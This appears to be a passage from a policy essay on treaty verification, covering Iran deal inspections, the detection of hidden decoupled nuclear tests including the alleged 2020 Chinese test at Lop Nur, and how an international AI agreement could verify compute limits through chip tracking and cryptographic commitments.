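In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit Iran's declared enrichment plants every day. The dispute was about undeclared sites, especially military ones.

Opponents of the Iran nuclear deal demanded "anytime, anywhere" access, a phrase the Reagan administration had used and then abandoned when Soviet inspectors could have claimed the same right. Obama's own energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, had already said in April 2015 that he expected such access. After the final text fell short of it, Secretary of State John Kerry said it had never been part of the negotiations.

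The deal instead set a timetable for resolving disputes over visits. If Iran objected to a visit, it had 14 days to settle the matter with the inspectors. An eight-member commission then had seven days to decide, and Iran had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. Five votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could together overrule Iran, Russia and China. Under the test ban treaty, an inspection request needed 30 of 51 votes.

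Whether 24 days was too long depended on what Iran might be hiding. Uranium leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to remove. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors out of a workshop for months and renovated it, but the inspectors still found traces of enriched uranium. Designing a bomb, however, requires computer modelling and tests with conventional explosives. A team could move the equipment for this work in an afternoon and leave little behind. The critics were right that 24 days was too long to catch such work, though inspectors might have missed it even with a two-day limit.

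Obama did not submit the Iran nuclear deal as a treaty, so 34 senators could not block it. Opponents needed a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto, and in September 2015 they could not get even the 60 Senate votes required to end debate. Because the deal was not a treaty, the next president could also leave it without anyone's approval.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. Trump complained that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. He also objected that the deal's main limits would expire, that it did not cover missiles, and that Iran could come close to a bomb even if it complied fully. Unlimited inspections would not have answered the last three objections.

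The inspectors' reports covered only what they had been able to examine. A week before Trump's announcement, Israel revealed that it had taken an archive of Iran's earlier weapons research from a warehouse in Tehran. In 2019 the IAEA found particles of processed uranium at another site in the city, which Iran had never declared and had emptied months before. The find supported both the critics' suspicion that Iran was still hiding things and the supporters' argument that uranium is hard to clean up. By then Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits in response to the American exit.

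### Different risks, different standards

In general, critics accused of inconsistency can fairly reply that agreements carry different risks. If Russia had hidden 100 warheads under New START, it would have added about 6 per cent to a force that could already destroy the United States. Enough hidden uranium for one bomb could have made Iran a nuclear power, and Iran had concealed nuclear work before. It therefore made sense to demand stricter inspections in Iran than in Russia.

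This answer works less well for the Moscow Treaty and New START, which limited the same kind of weapon in the same country. New START's limit was only 9 to 30 per cent below the Moscow Treaty's, depending on which end of the earlier treaty's range is used. Relations with Russia had worsened between the two treaties, notably when it invaded Georgia in 2008, and a senator could honestly have trusted Moscow less in 2010 than in 2003. But the presidency had also passed from a Republican to a Democrat, and the public record cannot show which change mattered more to Kyl or DeSutter.

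Others are easier to judge. Kerry asked for better monitoring of a Republican president's treaty in 2003, voted for it anyway, and then supported New START and negotiated the Iran deal. He consistently wanted more verification but was willing to accept less. Lugar usually asked what Americans would be able to see on the ground, which led him to oppose the test ban and support both treaties with Russia. Ken Allard, a retired army colonel, had studied the problems of verifying SALT II in 1981. In The Washington Times (2015), before the Iran deal was complete, he again asked how inspectors would detect concealment and who would judge the evidence.

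John Bolton was Trump's national security adviser when the United States left the Iran deal. According to Defense One (2018), he seemed to prefer the model of the Moscow Treaty whenever the extension of New START came up. The Moscow Treaty let the United States keep as many warheads in storage as it liked and gave it no new way to count Russia's.

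## Whether hidden nuclear tests can be caught, 2001 to 2026

In 1999 Kyl predicted that the United States would not soon be able to detect small nuclear tests with confidence. Scientists have since examined the question at length twice. In February 2026 the US government accused China of conducting the kind of muffled test Kyl had described.

### Three reviews

After the 1999 vote, Clinton asked General Shalikashvili, who had supported the treaty at the hearings, to find out what might persuade senators to support it. His report of January 2001 recommended ratification and more effort on monitoring. He also suggested that the president and the Senate review the treaty together every ten years and consider withdrawing if they had grave doubts. The reviews addressed the complaint that the treaty was permanent, which better monitoring could not have done. George W. Bush took office two weeks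 later and never asked the Senate to vote on the treaty again.

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) updated a 2002 technical study by the National Academy of Sciences. Both studies distinguish between detecting an event (noticing its signal) and identifying it (telling an explosion from an earthquake). Showing that an explosion was nuclear is a further step, and for small underground tests it may require an on-site inspection.

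The International Monitoring System had three certified stations in October 2000. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the system, reports that 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified by February 2026. The 500-ton figure in the table is the CTBTO's, and the others come from the two studies. All the figures are for explosions that nobody tries to hide.

| Setting | What monitors can do | Size of explosion |
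|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the world | Identify it as consistent with a nuclear test | About 500 tons or more |
| Underground, worldwide | Detect it | 10 to 100 tons or more |
| Novaya Zemlya, Russia | Detect it | 15 tons |
| North-east China, near North Korea | Detect it from about 300 km away | 1 to 2 tons |
| Atmosphere | Identify it as nuclear | 500 to 1,000 tons or more |
| Under water | Detect it | 1 ton |

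The United States also has its own classified network. The National Research Council judged it better than the international one, but secrecy limits what American diplomats can show other governments.

Kyl's forecast was therefore too pessimistic about tests that nobody tries to hide. The 2002 study concluded that a country could not be confident of concealing a test larger than one or two kilotons, but it might still be able to hide one of several hundred tons.

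### What a hidden test would take

The factor of about 70 that senators quoted in 1999 comes from a single 380-ton explosion, Sterling. In the only larger decoupled test on record, the Soviet Union fired 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity about 74 metres across at Azgir, Kazakhstan, in 1976. The cavity, left by an earlier 64-kiloton explosion, had roughly a third of the volume that Latter's rule required. Computer models adjusted to fit Sterling predicted a decoupling factor of 50 to 65. According to the National Research Council, the actual factor was 12 to 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion. A cheat can therefore lose most of the benefit of decoupling if the cavity is somewhat too small or the device somewhat too powerful.

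Dissolving a cavity in salt takes about seven cubic metres of water for every cubic metre of salt. By Latter's rule, a one-kiloton test a kilometre down would need about half a million cubic metres of fresh water. A cheating state would have to dispose of the brine unnoticed and then pump the cavity dry, which salt companies rarely do because an empty cavity may collapse. Finding enough water would be a major problem in north-western China, where the Lop Nur test site lies.

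Lop Nur probably has no salt suitable for decoupling. The National Research Council found no significant thickness of salt at the site, and China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez argue in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the site suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but a salt lake at the surface is different from a thick layer of salt deep underground.

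In hard rock, conventional explosions of up to about 10 tons have produced decoupling factors of 20 to 40. The council advised monitors to assume a factor of no more than 40. It thought a country trying to avoid detection would plan on only 10 to 20 and stay below 500 tons. Tunnel-shaped cavities are easier to dig than spheres but muffle the blast less. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives them a factor of about 5 to 10.

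Hard rock also leaks gas, because a decoupled explosion does not melt the rock and seal its cracks. Even if the seismic signal disappears, radioactive xenon may reach the surface, where monitors can now detect much smaller amounts than before. A country hiding a test must also prevent any sinking of the ground that satellite radar could measure, and keep everyone involved quiet. The council's seismologists did not find it credible that a country of concern to the United States could hide an explosion of 1 to 10 kilotons with a decoupling factor of 50 to 100.

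That appendix relies heavily on work by Sykes, a supporter of the treaty. Some weapons experts disagreed with the report, including Paul Robinson, the former Sandia director. He and his colleagues Foster and Scheber presented their objections at a Heritage Foundation event and published them in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2012).

The sceptics had a stronger argument about very small tests. In 2011 Spring wrote that a zero-yield ban "remains unverifiable", and quoted Ellen Tauscher, the State Department official campaigning for the treaty, admitting that a country might carry out a test too small to detect, though she called the possibility far-fetched. Spring was right about the physics, and the National Research Council agreed that nobody could rule out very small tests at Lop Nur or Novaya Zemlya without access to the sites.

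### What a small test could teach

The importance of hidden tests depends on what designers can learn from them. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarises the 2012 findings on this question. Tests barely above the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself can help with safety, some questions about computer models, and some simple fission designs. Explosions of up to 100 tons can also help a country develop low-yield fission weapons. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, designers can work on better implosion weapons, check some untried designs and prove compact ones.

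The 2002 study predicted that Russia and China would learn something useful from small hidden tests without adding much to the threat they already posed to the United States. Cohen made a similar argument in 1999. According to the study, less experienced countries would probably fail to hide a significant test.

China may have more to gain than the study implied. By 1996 it had carried out only 45 tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States, and its instruments were cruder. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026) suggests that a test with a yield of a few hundred tons could help China design small battlefield warheads for a war over Taiwan. Such warheads would not threaten the American deterrent as a whole, which was the standard Cohen used, but they could give China new options in a regional war.

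### The accusation of February 2026

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, a senior State Department official, DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and used decoupling to hide them (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He gave a date for only one test, 22 June 2020, and did not give its yield.

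On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that he called it a "probable explosion" in Geneva six days later. He said it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast.

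China called the charge groundless and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), Ambassador Li Song relied on a CTBTO statement that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. However, the network can identify only explosions above about 500 tons, so the lack of a detection does not rule out a smaller test.

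On 17 February the CTBTO added that its stations had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 GMT. Both were far below the 500-ton level, and the CTBTO could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a signal. Explosions mostly produce compressional waves, while earthquakes usually produce stronger shear waves. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which fits an explosion. But an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and Liang reports that NORSAR said it "cannot confirm or refute" the charge.

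### Explosion, earthquake or collapse

Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, notes that the CTBTO's coordinates put both events more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site. The coordinates are also almost 60 kilometres apart. Rombach suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the explosion, which is impossible if the coordinates are accurate. But they are probably rough because the signals were so faint, so both events could have happened in the same place, possibly the test site.

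Small tremors are also common in the region. Kitov searched the international data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals resembling those of earlier events nearby. He found 30 possible events, which an analyst would still have to check. Most occurred during working hours and in places with known activity, which suggests that many were mining blasts. The official catalogue for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4.

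Other public evidence has not resolved the question. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite photographs of the northern tunnel area taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. But a test could still have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in a tunnel without leaving visible traces. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, points out that nobody has announced detecting radioactive debris.

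American agencies may have evidence beyond the seismic readings, but NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw declined to say whether they did. If a spy or an intercepted message had already told them when the test took place, a tremor at that time would be strong corroboration. If analysts started with the tremor and then looked for an explanation, the evidence is much weaker, because they had many tremors to choose from. The CIA's false alarm over the Kara Sea earthquake in 1997 is a reason for caution. But PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) notes that members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed the allegation.

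### How large the explosion could have been

For explosions in hard rock, seismologists often use the formula

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *q*

where *m* is the magnitude and *q* is the yield in kilotons. With a magnitude of 2.75, log₁₀ *q* is −1.7 / 0.75, or about −2.27, so *q* is 0.0054 kilotons. A tamped explosion would therefore have been about 5 tons. NORSAR's estimate was 3 to 15 tons, according to Osugi, and Rombach gives the State Department's as 10.

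If the explosion was decoupled, its real yield was larger than 5.4 tons. The usual method is to multiply that figure by the decoupling factor, but this probably gives too low a result. The factor measures how much smaller the seismic waves become. In the formula, waves shrink more slowly than yield, so waves 20 times smaller imply an explosion more than 20 times smaller. The yields in the last column of the table correct for this because they are calculated by applying the formula to the size the waves would have had without the cavity.

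| Decoupling factor | Yield if the factor multiplies 5.4 tons | Yield if the factor applies to the waves |
|---|---|---|
| None (tamped) | 5 tons | 5 tons |
| 10, the most for a tunnel-shaped cavity | 54 tons | 120 tons |
| 20, low end for hard rock | 110 tons | 290 tons |
| 40, high end for hard rock | 220 tons | 740 tons |
| 70, seen only in salt | 380 tons | 1,600 tons |

The National Research Council supports the higher figures. It calculated from the Azgir data that a fully decoupled one-kiloton explosion in salt would have a magnitude of 2.4. On the same scale, a magnitude of 2.75 would mean a little over two kilotons.

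The formula is uncertain. It works well for a 2.1-kiloton Soviet explosion on the Kola Peninsula with a magnitude of 4.6, giving 1.6 kilotons. But it gives 140 kilotons for the 64-kiloton explosion at Azgir. It does worst with a 300-ton explosion in a Ukrainian coal mine with a magnitude of 3.3, giving about 30 tons, mainly because soft rock weakens the waves. Granite at Lop Nur should behave more like the Kola rock, but few nuclear explosions of known yield are small enough to test the formula near 5 tons. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude, which is quite possible with one good station, would change the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5.

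The yield could therefore have been anywhere from a few tons to around a kiloton, depending mostly on whether there was a cavity, which the seismic signal alone does not show. Rombach argues that 200 to 400 tons would be too large for a permitted experiment and so points strongly to a nuclear explosion. His argument is circular because he gets that estimate by assuming that China decoupled the explosion. Without a cavity, a few tons of conventional explosive could have produced the same signal.

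### What sceptics and supporters can claim

Sceptics can say that recent events support them. Kyl described a one-kiloton test that would look like a 14-ton one, and the US government now says that China muffled a test so that it looked even smaller. The international network could not identify it, and the public did not hear of it for more than five years. United24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a *Washington Post* report that American agencies believe China carried out a series of very small tests. If the agencies are right, Tauscher was wrong to call such cheating far-fetched.

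Supporters can answer that the network did record the signal from 720 kilometres away, even though it was smaller than the one in Kyl's example. And if American agencies did uncover a series of tests, that supports Cohen's view that a series is harder to hide than a single explosion. Floyd (2026), the head of the CTBTO, told the Geneva conference in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* that the sensors were never meant to work alone. The treaty also provides for consultations, confidence-building measures and on-site inspections, which its negotiators intended for disputes over events below the network's limits.

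None of those tools is available, because the treaty is not in force. Nine of the 44 required states still have to ratify it, including China and the United States. In 2025 the United States was the only country to vote against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, explaining that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification". A similar problem had held up the exchange of test data under the 1974 threshold treaty.

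American ratification alone would not have brought inspectors to Lop Nur, however. China and the other holdouts would also have had to ratify, and the Executive Council would have had to approve the inspection. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres across, so one area could not have covered both of the CTBTO's locations. Inspectors might have found nothing if the gas had stayed underground. But a request would have put pressure on China to explain the event while the evidence was fresh.

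China has made it easier for others to suspect secret tests. According to the Star Tribune, Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own test site. China and Russia also declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the Nevada site. Neither refusal proves that China tested a weapon, but China could have done more to clear its name.

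The 1999 objection was therefore partly right. Monitors can detect a small, muffled explosion at a well-watched test site but may be unable to identify it. A test of several hundred tons could plausibly go unidentified, but the far larger hidden tests that Helms and Lott described are not plausible.

### The Nevada tunnel and instruments on site

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site to study how to detect decoupled tests. NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, reported that researchers also released radioactive tracers and took measurements with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and gas samplers. They will use the data to check their models and improve detection software. The gas measurements may be especially useful because a decoupled test in hard rock can leak gas that reveals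 it.

The announcement presented the Chinese test as fact but offered no new evidence for it. The agency's head, Brandon Williams, said, "You cannot evade American innovation." If evasion were impossible, that would be a good argument for a test ban. But the agency gave no new detection limit, and one experiment with conventional explosives cannot show how well the United States would detect a nuclear test in a different cavity and different rock.

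Better seismology would not be enough to verify a zero-yield ban. According to *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), the international network is often said to detect nothing below about one ton of TNT equivalent. Yet an explosion tens of thousands of times smaller, equal to a few tens of grams of TNT, is enough to show that a test went beyond what the ban allows.

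Rusten proposes that the five main nuclear powers let one another, or independent scientists, install neutron detectors at their test sites. A self-sustaining chain reaction releases far more neutrons than a permitted experiment, so the detectors could tell the two apart without relying on seismic waves. The governments could do this voluntarily before the treaty takes effect. The detectors would address much of Kyl's concern about tiny explosions at known sites, but a country could still test in a tunnel dug somewhere else.

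## What an AI agreement could verify and what it would leave uncertain

Inspectors checking an agreement to limit artificial intelligence could watch the data centres they knew about, but a country might have others. Neutron detectors at nuclear test sites have the same weakness. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold talks on AI, which the White House said would begin by November. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), also from September, explored how far each country could check the other's promises.

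### Chips, power and buildings

Developers build an AI model from data, algorithms and computation. Data and algorithms are fairly easy to copy or hide, but computation needs machines. During training, specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers by doing arithmetic on huge amounts of text and other data. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. An agreement could set a training compute threshold, and limit training runs that use more computation than that or require countries to declare them.

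The H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but might manage half that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP lasting 100 days would therefore need about 23,000 H100s, and the chips alone would draw about 16 megawatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists such long periods of high power use as one sign of a large training run. The buildings, cooling equipment and power lines are also hard to hide from satellites.

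Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study by Harack, Trager and colleagues. TSMC in Taiwan dominates the manufacture of these chips. Governments could therefore count new chips at the factory and follow them to data centres.

A satellite photograph cannot show what the chips are computing. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers (inference). SALT II's counting rules addressed a similar problem with hidden warheads. An AI agreement could treat every large group of chips as if it were training a forbidden model, but that would also rule out most of the useful work the chips do.

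| What an agreement would check | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Where advanced chips are | Factory and sales records, declarations, inspections | Chips sold before tracking began, secret production |
| How large a training run is | Number of chips, running time, power use | Runs divided among several sites |
| What a data centre is computing | Inspectors and recording equipment | Nobody has yet proved the equipment at scale |
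| Whether researchers obey limits | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Important experiments can be small |

Software can help distinguish training from other work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it does so accurately when a cloud company cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to mislead it.

### The Oxford scheme

Harack and colleagues began with four pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could split a large training run among many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms might rapidly increase what a given amount of computation could achieve. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

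One proposed scheme would put special-purpose equipment in each data centre to record what the chips did without revealing it. The equipment would turn the data, including the model and its code, into a short string of characters called a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can work out the data from the string, but anyone who later receives the data can recalculate the string and check whether it matches, so the operator cannot secretly substitute different data.

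The check would take place in a neutral data centre that both countries had built, inspected and secured together. The country under inspection would send encrypted data there. Computers would confirm that the data matched the earlier commitments and then test whether the work had followed the rules, for example by checking the size of a training run. The other country would learn only the result.

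Some AI chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. Adding new features would take years, and a country could not easily prove that such a complex chip had no hidden functions. Separate equipment on the data centre's network would be simpler to make and inspect, and according to the study, engineers might design and install it in as little as several months. But the study did not determine how difficult and expensive this would be on a large scale. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the idea. The inspecting country would keep a timestamped fingerprint of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic.

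If the scheme worked, it would ease the problem that William Colby raised about Soviet colonels in Lockheed's workshops. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors walking through a data centre to learn little beyond the layout, machines and cabling they came to check. The secrets would stay encrypted. Governments would still have to trust the encryption to withstand the world's best hackers, and the study lists this among the questions that most need research.

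The study concluded that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could probably do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools were still not ready to deploy as of 1 December 2026. A treaty that paused training now would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on satellites and inspectors, and the new tools would let countries switch them back on. A shutdown would be very expensive but much easier to check, just as the 1987 missile treaty became easier to verify once it banned the missiles completely.

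Harack and colleagues were least hopeful about verifying AI in weapons and other mobile devices with sensitive uses. They expected that even five years of serious work would allow only limited verification of rules for AI-enabled weapons, because an army would not want a rival examining its weapons. They also doubted that governments could verify much about people. A country can show inspectors what one research team is doing, but it cannot easily show that no other team exists. Daley took the title of his article from this problem of proving a negative.

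### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, proposed a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task could cause human extinction. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such AI until researchers knew how to do so safely.

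The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much computation, so the treaty would have banned its training.

Governments would enforce these limits by finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones and giving inspectors continuing physical access to them. Nobody would be allowed to keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would need about four years to complete 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would have a long time to find a single hidden group of that size.

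Since better algorithms could make up for smaller training runs, the treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized runs used only approved methods.

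Under the proposal, the world would give up some useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might leak sensitive information, and a government could abuse its power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks but accept them because they consider an unrestricted race far more dangerous. They also concede that a secret state project might defeat the agreement, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it.

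### What monitors could miss

Any threshold leaves some activity unmonitored by design, because monitoring every small experiment would burden universities and ordinary businesses for little benefit. The parties also have to decide which chips to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, covers specialised AI chips but not the graphics chips in home computers. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful home graphics chips are nearly as capable as the specialised ones.

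Undeclared facilities are a more serious gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects monitors to know about almost all large groups of chips but warns that a violator might have small secret data centres. Counting chips helps, because each chip that inspectors account for is one that a secret project does not have. But the count would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips, each as fast as an H100, and inspectors account for 99 per cent of them. The other 100,000, working together at half speed, could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours. They would also draw about 70 megawatts, so a country would struggle to hide them in one place. If inspectors accounted for 99.99 per cent, the missing 1,000 chips could still do the same computation in about 23 days.

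A 1 per cent tolerance, like the one in the fissile material proposal Krass discussed, would therefore make a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP almost meaningless. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

A less ambitious agreement could tolerate more error. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies report how they use their chips and that outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that thorough audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. In their example, a company slows down by cutting the share of its computation used to make AI more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. If the error were six percentage points, the true share might be 26 per cent, which would still be a large cut.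 The same error would be far too large for a ban on big training runs.

Some research needs very little computation. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared training methods and data from 2019 to 2025 by training models with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP each, a thousandth of the lower threshold in the proposed treaty. It found that better data had improved efficiency by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. A treaty that restricted only algorithms would therefore not cover what may be the larger source of progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also considers reviewing training data, but acknowledges that negotiators may find it hard to define which improvements in data are forbidden.

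### How a fixed threshold becomes outdated

Improvements in efficiency weaken a threshold even if everyone obeys it. If *T* is the threshold and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a legal run can produce a model that would originally have needed

*T* × *g*^*t*

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that *g* is about 3. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. To keep capability at the same limit, governments would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year. It would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and the limit of 16 chips would fall to one in about two and a half years. This is why the proposed treaty restricts research as well as training.

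The rate of progress is uncertain. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, slightly less than a doubling each year, but they come from tests of only small models on fairly easy questions. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A jump of that size would immediately make a threshold about two years out of date.

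New data suggest that AI progress may have accelerated. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

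Developers can lower loss by using more computation or by using it more efficiently, so these figures do not show how fast efficiency is improving. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up by applying two years of research at once. Even so, a threshold based on the earlier trend could have been badly out of date within months.

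Pachocki proposes that companies base shared limits on loss, which would account for efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining results although they came almost three years apart, so most of the progress between them came from later training.

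A model's loss is also much harder for another country to check than the number of chips, because inspectors would have to test the model itself. Negotiators may choose to limit computation because they can verify it. The National Reconnaissance Office paper described this temptation.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Efficiency gains in AI training resemble decoupling, because both reduce the evidence without reducing the result. An explosion muffled in a cavity releases as much energy as an unmuffled one, and a more efficient training run can produce an equally capable model with fewer chips. But physics limits decoupling, and no nuclear test has shown a factor much above the 70 measured in the Sterling test. If AI efficiency triples every year, it will improve by more than that in four years, and nobody knows its limit. Ordinary scientific progress also weakens an AI threshold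 without anyone intending to cheat, whereas a country has to dig a cavity on purpose.

AI training would be easier to monitor than nuclear testing in some ways. A nuclear explosion is over in an instant, while a large training run can last for months and uses chips from a handful of factories, so inspectors would have many chances to notice it. But a seismograph hundreds of kilometres away can record an explosion without the testing country's permission. Computation sends out no comparable signal, so a country would have to cooperate much more in its own monitoring.

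The most important difference is that a single violation could achieve more under an AI agreement than under a nuclear test ban. In 1999 William Cohen was willing to tolerate small hidden tests because they could not undermine the American nuclear deterrent. A country that learned something from such a test would still have to build and deploy weapons. A trained model is already a working product, and its owner can copy it like any other file. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, one successful secret project could be decisive, so a high probability of catching a long series of violations would not be reassuring.

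A model trained just above the proposed limit would not be decisive today. DeepSeek-R1 used four times as much computation without overturning the balance of power. A secret project in 2025 that slightly exceeded the limit would probably have produced something weaker than models anyone could download. Its owner would also have needed chips to run it, and large-scale use would have given monitors another chance to find those chips.

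That safety margin shrinks as efficiency improves, and nobody knows how large it is. The National Research Council could estimate what a country would learn from a 100-ton explosion because weapons designers had decades of test results. There is no comparable record of how much computation makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold for this reason, but that makes it harder to monitor.

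Even prompt detection might leave little time to respond. The proposed treaty lets countries keep their chips so that people can continue using existing AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a government that openly abandoned the agreement might therefore advance quickly. If countries instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose much more of AI's benefit.

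A government's temptation to cheat would depend on whether it believed it could control a superintelligence. A government convinced that nobody could would have little reason to build one in secret. One that expected to control it might see a chance to dominate every rival, and would have far more to gain from a hidden data centre than Russia or China would from a small nuclear test.

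## Whether opponents of an AI treaty could use the same argument

Sincere sceptics have reason to oppose an AI treaty because someone might hide a data centre, and people who oppose it for other reasons could use the same argument as a respectable excuse. In August 2026 Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, warned that trying to settle doubts about cheating on an AI agreement could create new doubts.

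### Daley's loop

Daley imagines an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Training would stay legal, but each country would get some warning of what the other was building.

Inspectors checking the size of a declared run might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also help a rival work out how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did secret military work. Even a series of short compliance reports might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

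Each government limits what inspectors can see because it fears spying. These limits leave doubt about whether the other side is complying. Politicians, officials and security agencies whose support the treaty needs then cite that doubt to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification requires more access, which renews the fear of spying. Better technology does not necessarily help, because software that is better at detecting a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from the same data.

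Daley expects some verification demands to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". This is a warning, since no AI agreement exists yet. The cycle of demands can also end whenever a government accepts the remaining doubt. The Reagan administration did so in 1987, when it dropped "anytime, anywhere" inspections after its own agencies objected to Soviet visits. But Reagan wanted that treaty, and an opponent would have less reason to accept the doubt.

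### What inspection gives away

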